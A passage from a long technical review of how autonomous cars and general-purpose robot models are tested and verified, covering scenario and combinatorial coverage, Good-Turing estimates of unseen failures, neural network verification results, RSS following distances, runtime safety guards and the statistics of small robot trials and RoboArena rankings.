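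Retraining makes all of these scores less reliable as a record of testing. It changes the weights, so the same tests produce different activations in the next release. This means 92 per cent coverage of the new network is not comparable with 90 per cent coverage of the old one. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl also point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that developers need extra resources to measure structural coverage again each time they train a model.

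### Coverage of roads and conditions

A list of road conditions stays the same when the model changes. Such a list usually starts from the operational design domain. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing this domain, and ISO 34504 provides matching tags for scenarios, such as road type, weather and lighting. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed measuring the tests of any autonomous robot by the range of situations they include. The measure was meant to be a percentage, with 100 per cent achievable in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide them by.

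de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define a score that meets it. They pair every scenario category, such as "cut-in", with every tag, such as "vehicle on the left", and choose a required number of examples n. A pair with N examples scores N/n, up to a maximum of 1, and coverage is the average over all pairs. With n = 100, a pair with 40 examples therefore contributes 0.4.

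They applied the score to drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, with 18 tags. Coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. A second measure, the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario, was only about 75 per cent. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that fit the categories. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the second measure to 100 per cent.

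The example shows how much a coverage score depends on the list used to calculate it. Every category and tag described cars and trucks on a motorway, so full coverage is no evidence about pedestrians. de Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage of a list from the list's completeness, and leave measuring completeness to future work.

There is little evidence that tests chosen for situation coverage find more faults than randomly generated tests. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted faults in simple driving software and compared the two approaches. Situation coverage performed only very slightly better. Hawkins and Alexander expect a larger benefit with more complex and mature software, but their experiment did not test this.

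### Combinations of conditions

A car may handle rain and darkness separately but fail when it is both dark and raining. Suppose a developer describes driving by ten conditions, each with four possible values. Testing every combination would take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, tests, but covering every pair of values takes only a few dozen well-chosen ones. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs, and each test covers 45 of them.

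Engineers call this pairwise, or 2-way, coverage. More generally, t-way coverage is the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set of tests.

| Values combined | Number of combinations | Tests needed (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

When each condition has four possible values, covering every combination of values for every set of t conditions takes at least 4^t tests, because each set has 4^t combinations and a test includes only one of them. The number needed is often higher. For example, sixteen tests can cover every pair of values for at most five conditions, so ten conditions need more than sixteen.

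Pairwise tests can miss any failure that requires three conditions together, such as a wet road, a low sun and a cyclist. Three conditions have 64 combinations of values, and 30 tests can cover at most 30 of them. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites a finding by the American standards institute NIST that combinations of at most four to six values can trigger every failure. The finding concerns conventional software, where a fault often depends on a few conditions in the code. There is no obvious reason to expect the same limit in a model that responds to every pixel. If the limit did hold for driving, 6-way coverage would be enough, and a simulator could run the thousands of tests it requires.

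Testers also have to divide continuous quantities into a few ranges, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. If one range for speed is 20 to 40 miles per hour, a test at 25 counts as covering the whole range. A car would then pass even if it could stop for a pedestrian behind a parked van at 25 miles per hour but not at 35.

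### Training coverage and test coverage

The same count can describe the training data, where it indicates which conditions a model has had a chance to learn. This training coverage differs from test coverage, which indicates where someone has checked the result. A developer could have recordings from every kind of junction in a city but have tested the release at only half of those kinds.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares two datasets by measuring the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. Suppose the tests contain 700 of the 720 pairs, and the training data contain 590 of those 700. About 16 per cent of the tested pairs are then new to the model. A developer should report results on these new pairs separately, because only they show how the model performs on unfamiliar pairs. Adding the tests that contain them to the training data would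 reduce the share of new pairs to zero.

### Estimating the chance of something new

None of these measures covers failures of a kind nobody has listed. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often such failures will occur, using only the failures already logged. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the method came out of wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

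Suppose a fleet has logged 400 failures, and 60 of them are singletons, meaning that each is the only one of its type. If each failure in turn were compared with the other 399, only the 60 singletons would be of a new type. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is therefore 60/400, or 15 per cent.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type i makes up a share p_i of all failures, the chance that it appears exactly once among n failures is n·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

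Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The term (1 − p_i)^(n−1) is the chance that type i is missing from the first n − 1 failures, and p_i is the chance that the next failure is of that type. The sum is therefore the chance that failure n is of a new type. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that the estimate describes a log one entry shorter than the real one. With 400 entries, the difference hardly matters.

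The find-and-fix calculation required the rate of every type of failure to compute the remaining risk. With this method, the developer does not need those rates or even the number of types. If the 400 failures came from four million miles, the 60 singletons imply a failure of a new type about once every 67,000 miles.

A similar formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a type seen exactly once before. It divides twice the number of types seen exactly twice by n. If 40 types have been seen twice in 400 failures, the chance is 80/400, or 20 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this reasoning to conditions that are absent from a dataset or too rare in it for a model to be reliable in them. According to the paper, the link between such estimates and the risks of deployed machine learning has been little explored.

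### When the estimate stops applying

The estimate assumes independent failures, stable conditions and an agreed list of types. If one flooded street stops twenty cars in an evening, the log gains twenty failures of one type, and the estimate falls although nobody has learned anything about other streets. How engineers define the types matters even more. If they merge similar types until only 20 singletons remain, the estimate drops from 15 to 5 per cent with no additional driving.

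Repairing the system while failures are still being logged also distorts the count. If engineers remove each type of failure the first time it occurs, every type will be a singleton in the log, even if it would have recurred. The count therefore has to come from one unchanged release.

A developer who checks the estimated chance of a new kind of failure after every test, and stops when it looks low, may have stopped when the estimate was low by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session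 was below 10 per cent.

Road safety needs far lower rates. If a log has no singletons (failure types seen exactly once), the estimate is zero, but by the 3/n rule, ruling out rare new types of fatal failure still takes hundreds of millions of miles. The estimate also gives a scraped kerb the same weight as a death.

Expanding to a new city changes how often each type of situation occurs. Li and colleagues' method can correct for this by weighting each failure, much as importance sampling does. It works only if the developer knows the ratio of each situation's new frequency to its old one, and that ratio has an upper limit. A developer cannot reweight drives in Phoenix to represent a city with heavy snow, because those drives include none.

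Retraining is a worse problem because the new model may have types of failure that the old one lacked, which can raise the chance of meeting a new type. The bound depends on that chance never rising as the log grows, which holds for an unchanged system under stable conditions. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the rate can change arbitrarily between observations, because past results then give no information about the next one. Unless the developer can limit what retraining changed, it has to start a new log with each release. A release might have only about 30 injury crashes in eleven weeks, so every singleton would move the estimate by more than three percentage points.

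### Scenario saturation

Researchers use similar reasoning to decide when they have recorded enough traffic. As a collection grows, new kinds of scenario appear less often, so it seems to approach saturation. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method by Hauer and colleagues that treats recording as repeated draws from an urn. The analyst assumes that an unseen category occurs with probability p in each scenario, and calculates how large the collection must be to include every category with a given confidence.

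If one in 10,000 scenarios belongs to a category, about 30,000 scenarios must be recorded for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Covering a hundred categories that rare with the same confidence takes about 76,000. These figures depend on the assumed frequency. A category ten times rarer needs ten times as many recordings, so if further recordings add no new categories, that shows only that the common ones have been found.

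Checking a finished list against new events avoids that assumption. Waymo, for example, checked its scenario library against 419 simulated crashes and found that a quarter were missing. If the crashes were independent, the true share missing is between about 21 and 29 per cent, allowing only for random variation. The library now includes those crashes, so measuring it again would require a new set of events.

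### Coverage scores and failures on the road

No published study appears to have compared a coverage score with a system's later failures on public roads. The nearest evidence comes from studies that use altered images or faults planted in simulators, and from work such as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), which uses coverage to predict classification errors. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe. Low coverage is more informative because it shows the developer which gaps to fill, such as the lack of any test that combines a freeway, a work zone and darkness.

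A proper study would record the coverage of each release before deployment and compare it with the release's incident rate. It would also have to keep the number of tests constant, since a larger suite tends to cover more and find more failures. A developer that deployed a new release every eleven weeks would get fewer than five of these comparisons a year.

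## Formal proofs and runtime guards

Tests can only sample what a release will do, but a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Some researchers try to prove facts about a neural network's outputs. Others try to prove that a car or robot will keep a safe distance whatever its network outputs.

### How a verifier checks a network

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines verification as deciding whether a network's output N(x) satisfies an output specification Ψ for every input x that satisfies an input specification Φ. The usual example is local robustness. An engineer takes an image that the network classifies correctly, lets every colour value change by up to ε, and asks whether any of the resulting images could get a different label. If ε is 1/255, each value can move one step up or down on the usual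 scale of 0 to 255. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so there can be up to 3³⁰⁷² resulting images, too many to test one by one.

In bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could produce. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives only y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the separate ranges don't record that the two neurons can never both output 1.

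Branch and bound splits the region and tries again. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y ≤ 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and again y ≤ 1. Both halves satisfy the property, which completes the proof. If one half had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it further until it proved the property, found a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or ran out of time.

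Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since 30 neurons that might each be on or off can create over a billion cases. The best tools therefore use bounds that depend on the input. In the example, max(0, x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on shared problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines input-dependent bounds with branch and bound. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

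| Network | Size | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52-by-52-pixel images | At least one box still finds the object | 66 of 72 proved |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | Same label for ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
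| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label when values change by up to 1 to 15 steps | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | Suitable turn advice over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 of 186 proved, 47 disproved |

Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. The competition's winner proved every property of VGG16 but only three-fifths of the transformers' properties, although VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. VLA driving models are also built from transformers, and the one retrained in RefineDrive has four billion parameters, 29 times as many as VGG16.

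The regions are also very small. One benchmark tests classifiers for indoor robots against camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that local robustness covers only a tiny region around each reference image. If a pedestrian takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, and the proof no longer applies.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

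Verifiers are software, and they sometimes give wrong answers. One tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer properties, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Rounding can also lead tools to contradict each other. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one property counted as both true and false. The rules allow this if a counterexample holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

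A proof about a network applies to one set of weights, so each retraining invalidates it, but the verifier can run again automatically. The time limits for all 3,618 of the competition's problems added up to less than 150 hours per tool. Finding a property worth proving is much harder than rerunning the verifier.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

A developer wants the network to report a pedestrian in every image that shows one. To state this property formally, an engineer would have to define Φ as the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. Local robustness needs only a reference image and a number, but this set includes images of people of every size and posture, at every distance, in any clothing and light, including people partly hidden behind objects. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but that few make sense and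 "one cannot describe which ones". A program that could decide exactly which images belong in the set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

People state requirements about objects in the world, but a network receives lists of numbers that don't refer to those objects on their own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this problem the embedding gap.

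CAMUS avoids this problem by adding a simulator to the proof. Let s describe a scene, including where a pedestrian stands, and let g(s) be the image the simulator draws. The verifier checks N(g(s)) for every s in a chosen range, so the simulator provides the missing definition of a pedestrian. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a trained image generator in the same way. If the proof fails, the method can usually produce an image that the system gets wrong, which helps developers.

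The competition included a problem of this kind. A generator drew camera images of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checked whether a second network estimated the distance correctly. Only five numbers controlled each image. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. Such a proof covers only the vehicles or pedestrians that the generator can draw, so it has the same weakness as a simulator test when the generator was not trained on a certain kind of object.

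### Keeping a safe distance from other cars

Rules are much easier to write about positions and speeds than about pixels. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They argued that a safety record based on miles driven has to start again whenever the planning software changes, whereas a rule can stay the same from one release to the next.

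RSS is meant to ensure that a car will not cause a crash and will allow for reasonable mistakes by others. If every driver followed the RSS rules, there would be no crashes. RSS cannot ensure that a car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on every side cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

The central rule sets a minimum following distance. As *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it,

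d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate before responding, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The response time is half a second, a is 3 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. In the worst case the rear car speeds up to 21.5 metres per second and covers 10.4 metres before braking, then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance falls to 24 metres.

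The gap nearly halves if we assume stronger brakes, but the proof then holds only if the car brakes that hard every time. If the car kept the 43-metre gap on a road so wet that it could brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it would hit the stopped car at about 11 metres per second.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves formal safety theorems for RSS when two cars travel in the same direction and when they approach each other in one lane. For approaching cars, the distance between them must be long enough for both to respond and brake. If each car had the rear car's original figures, they would need to start responding when they were 136 metres apart.

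### Reachable sets and barrier functions

RSS supplies formulas for particular arrangements of cars. Reachability analysis is more general. It computes R(t), the set of all states the system could be in at time t, given every permitted starting state, every permitted movement by others and every permitted error. If U is the set of unsafe states, such as collisions, the condition to prove is

R(t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

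or in words, that no reachable state is unsafe at any time up to T. For example, suppose a pedestrian stands 4 metres from a car's path and can move at up to 2 metres per second. Ignoring the width of both, the pedestrian cannot reach the path in less than two seconds. A plan that takes the car past in 1.5 seconds is safe under these assumptions. A plan that takes 2.5 seconds is not, even though the pedestrian will probably stay put.

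Exact reachable sets are rarely practical to compute, so tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain R(t). If the larger set avoids U, the proof holds. If it overlaps U, the system may still be safe, but proving it requires tighter bounds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that also entered the competition, can analyse a neural network together with the vehicle it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over a set period. The guarantee ends at time T, but engineers can extend it by approving only plans that end with the car stopped somewhere safe.

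A control barrier function has no such time limit. It is a function h(x) of the system's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In every state in the set, some available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where α is a positive constant. If the controller always picks such an action, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never falls below zero. The system therefore never leaves the safe set, a property called forward invariance.

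If a robot arm moves at speed v towards a person standing still at distance d, and must stay at least half a metre away, then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 0.5 per second, the arm can approach at up to 0.75 metres per second when it is two metres away and up to 0.25 metres per second at one metre, and it must stop at half a metre.

This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. For a real machine, h must also allow for limited braking, and a suitable function is hard to find. Researchers can train a neural network as a similar safety certificate and then verify it. In one competition benchmark, the verifier had to prove forward invariance over the whole bounded state space, with the machine's dynamics and controller included. The winner proved 6 of 12 cases and disproved the other 6. Each state had only two to six variables, and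 the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

### Guards that check a learned planner

A runtime guard, such as the layer that checks Waymo's planned paths, can apply rules like these to each action the planner proposes. A proof for an ideal guard would show that the executed action is safe whatever the planner proposes, provided that the description of the scene is accurate to within a stated error and the assumptions about braking and other road users hold. Because the proof does not depend on the planner's weights, it still holds after the planner is retrained, as long as the guard and the vehicle stay the same.

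Perception is different because the proof takes the description of the scene as given. If a retrained network no longer detects a pedestrian it used to detect, the guard never receives the pedestrian's position and may approve a path through the pedestrian. Developers can't rule this out by proof because they lack a specification, in terms of pixels, of what the network should detect. They have to show by testing that each new release still detects objects well enough. They can reduce this work by giving the guard its own sensors and a detector that they don't retrain along with the planner. In an end-to-end model, perception and planning usually change together. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges for such models.

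*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for TFv6, an end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake command or the steering command. The guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the model's output.

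Most rules that limit speed start from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time, √(2·a·d), where a is its braking deceleration and d is the distance available. With braking of 4 metres per second squared and 8 metres left before a red light, that speed is 8 metres per second, so the guard brakes a car travelling at 10. The obstacle rule leaves out acceleration during the response time, so it uses a shorter distance than RSS, 35 metres instead of 43 with the figures from the following-distance example. The omission is partly justified because the guard also blocks the throttle when an obstacle is on the planned path and is not clearly pulling away.

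The team tested the guard in the CARLA simulator, version 0.9.15, on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses unfamiliar objects or layouts. The team ran each route three times and did not retrain the model.

| Measure | Model alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
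| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The headline reduction of "up to 53%" refers to pedestrian collisions. If the percentages are out of 300 runs, those collisions fell from 19 to 9, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty even if the guard had no effect. The drop in layout collisions, from 45 to 23, is stronger evidence that the guard works. The model's overall scores without the guard came from a public leaderboard, but the team ran the guarded version itself, so small differences may not be due to the guard.

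The guard depends heavily on the model it checks. It reads the model's detected objects, scene map and planned path, along with radar returns. Radar lets it react to a solid object that the camera network does not recognise, such as a wall painted to look like open road. But the obstacle rule ignores anything too far from the model's planned path, and it becomes more permissive when the model appears to be steering around an obstacle. Retraining can change both the planned path and the detections, so the developer would still have to check that these signals were reliable, even though the guard's code would be the same.

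### Separation between robots and people

Factories have long used a simpler guard, which slows or stops a robot when a person comes too close. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines the protective separation distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second.

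| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.80 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
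| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |

The total is 1.42 metres. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in half the time, and the total falls to 0.90 metres. The formula does not depend on how the robot chooses its movements, so engineers can use the same calculation for a retrained policy. However, if the new policy makes the robot carry heavier loads, they have to measure its stopping time again.

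Separation protects people from being struck but not from other harm. A robot could keep its distance and still leave a stove on or put a glass down on the edge of a table. A robot that has to stay 1.42 metres away also can't hand someone a cup. For close work, ISO/TS 15066 also allows contact if the robot limits its force and pressure.

### Mistaken perception, excessive caution and conflicting rules

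The most serious weakness of these methods is that a valid proof gives no protection when the car misperceives the scene. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems should detect every object. They claim that this would let a developer support a target of one fatality per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

The saving comes from multiplying small probabilities. Suppose each of two subsystems has a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing a dangerous object in any hour. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it in the same hour is about 1 in 900 million. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that makes both subsystems fail, such as fog or a gap in common training data, the chance rises to about 1 in 3 million. Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes this argument more convincing,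 but someone still has to measure how often they fail together.

A safety proof has to make assumptions about other road users. If it allows every physically possible movement, an oncoming car might swerve across the road at any moment, and the only safe plan may be not to drive. If it assumes that other drivers stay in their lanes, the proof fails when one of them doesn't. RSS takes a middle course by assuming reasonable behaviour, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on the exact figures that define it. This makes the assumptions public and open to challenge, but they may still be wrong. Developers can use recorded traffic to estimate how often people break them.

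A guard can also make a car too cautious. In the Fail2Drive runs, the three collision rates fell by a total of 12 percentage points, while penalties for driving too slowly rose by almost 20 points, so at least some of the extra delays did not prevent a collision. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not treat a cautious stop and a collision as similar failures, which is right for stops that prevent a crash. But in one of their examples, the model steers into the oncoming lane and the guard stops the car there because it has no permitted way forward. The benchmark records a timeout, but on a real road the car would be in the path of oncoming traffic.

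Rules can also conflict. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues apply the strictest limit, which works for their speed rules because braking can satisfy all of them. It fails when a rule requires the car to move, for example to leave a railway crossing or let an ambulance through. A rule to keep traffic moving can also conflict with a rule to wait for a stopped school bus. Engineers can rank the rules in advance and prove that the car breaks a lower-ranked rule only to obey a higher one. The proof would not show that the ranking is right, so the developer has to defend the ranking in the safety case.

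## Trials of general-purpose robot models

A guard can keep a robot arm away from people, but developers still have to test whether the arm can fold a shirt properly. They have the robot repeat the task and count the successes. A general-purpose model may have to learn hundreds of tasks, and each attempt takes a real robot minutes, so developers often test a task only ten or twenty times.

### How developers score a trial

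A tester lays out the objects, gives the robot an instruction, and lets it work until it finishes or time runs out. In Amin and colleagues' espresso trials for RECAP, the robot had 200 seconds to complete every step without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds). In box assembly, it had 600 seconds to fold and stack a box. Human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combined their ratings into a pass or a fail.

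Robots can also earn partial credit on long tasks. Ai and colleagues score π0.7 out of nine on making a peanut butter sandwich, with points for taking the lid off the jar, covering the bread and cutting all the way through. Progress scores give more information than a pass or fail, but a robot that often nearly finishes can score well while rarely completing the task. *WorldLeague*, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks, therefore reports progress and full success separately, and counts a success only if the robot reaches the whole goal without breaking any constraint. According to *WorldLeague* (2026), the best of 13 AI systems, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 28.58 out of 100 for progress and fully completed 13 of the 60 tasks.

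### What a small number of trials can show

If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 78 to 97 per cent. A robot with a true rate of 78 per cent would still succeed 45 or more times in about one of every forty such trials, and the upper limit follows from the same reasoning. A robot with a 78 per cent success rate fails about seven times as often as one with a 97 per cent success rate.

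A robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure comes from applying RAND's formula for miles driven without a death to attempts instead of miles. The same formula gives how many consecutive successes a developer needs to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below a chosen level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Robot time at five minutes each |
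|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

These figures assume independent attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shared equipment, shared operators or continuous running can make the results of attempts correlated. If a team runs 50 attempts in five sessions of ten, and the correlation between results in the same session is 0.2, the 50 attempts provide as much information as about 18 independent ones (50/(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

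Distinguishing two policies with similar success rates can take hundreds of trials. If one succeeds in 60 per cent of 20 attempts and the other in 70 per cent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.21)/20), or 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing these rates reliably takes about 356 attempts per policy. It also cites an audit of LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, which found that many published improvements were not statistically significant.

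*Robo-Harness K1* (2026) gave extra perception tools to an AI agent that controls a simulated robot, and tested it on altered versions of LIBERO tasks. Over all 60 tasks, successes rose from 38 to 56, which is convincing evidence that the tools helped. The paper also claims that spatial tasks gained the most, but it has too little data to support this. On one set of ten spatial tasks, successes rose from five to nine. Both versions of the agent attempted the same ten tasks, so only the tasks with different outcomes count. Even if there were just four of these and all favoured the new tools, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

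Ai and colleagues make the bolder claim, from a similarly small sample, that π0.7 performs comparably to experienced human operators at folding a shirt. Ten operators each made three attempts by remotely controlling a pair of industrial arms. None had folded shirts with these arms before, and π0.7 had not been trained on folding data from them. The operators reportedly succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. But 30 attempts cannot produce a rate of 80.6 per cent, since 24 successes would be 80.0 and 25 would be 83.3. Even with 24 successes, the operators' true rate could be anywhere between 61 and 92 per cent. The model may well match them, but a ten-point gap could easily go undetected in a trial this small.

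Sequential testing lets teams learn more from each trial. A sequential test checks results as they arrive, corrects for the repeated checking, and stops once the results are clear enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this method to graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, reports that a sequential test on graded scores needed about 45 per cent fewer trials on real robots. In one case, it took 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail scoring. This helps developers choose between policies but reveals little about the risk of rare accidents, because a high progress score is not evidence that the robot won't drop a knife.

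Simulators can also help if their errors are measured. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with simulated ones to produce a confidence interval for real-world performance. One way to do this is to run the same cases in simulation and in reality, then use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. The small number of real trials still limits what the correction can detect.

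### Ranking policies in RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation of robot policies among seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, then runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policy is which. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice.

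A statistical model turns these choices into a ranking. In the standard version, each policy has an ability θ, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))). Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of each kind of task and for how well each policy suits that kind of task.

RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each comparison's task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, or 612 per policy. The comparisons reproduced the ranking from this full set more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This is a strong argument for varying test conditions rather than standardising them. However, the check favoured RoboArena somewhat, because the full set contained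 the same tasks as its comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones.

RoboArena had logged 10,783 attempts by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the project for publishing neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The number of trials per policy is easy to work out for the original experiment, but harder for the continuing evaluation, because volunteers run it and do not always complete the comparisons they take on. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that the leaderboard now flags policies with few samples.

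A ranking is also the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. Adding the same amount to every policy's θ leaves the predictions unchanged, so seven dangerous policies could produce the same ranking as seven safe ones. A trained evaluator screens each new policy before it joins the pool, much as a test driver would, so the rankings exclude policies that fail this check. When two policies made equal progress, evaluators often preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, which a safety assessor might not.

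NVIDIA says that policies rank in the same order in its RoboLab simulator as in RoboArena, which uses real trials. Its ranking test for the driving simulator OmniDreams had no comparison with real trials. Absolute success rates in RoboLab were low, though. One policy, π0-FAST, succeeded in 98 of 420 simulated attempts (23 per cent). *RoboLab* (2026) used ten attempts per task and warns that the error on a single task's success rate is then about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50 per cent. It recommends at least 100 attempts for claims about individual tasks.

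### New homes and altered scenes

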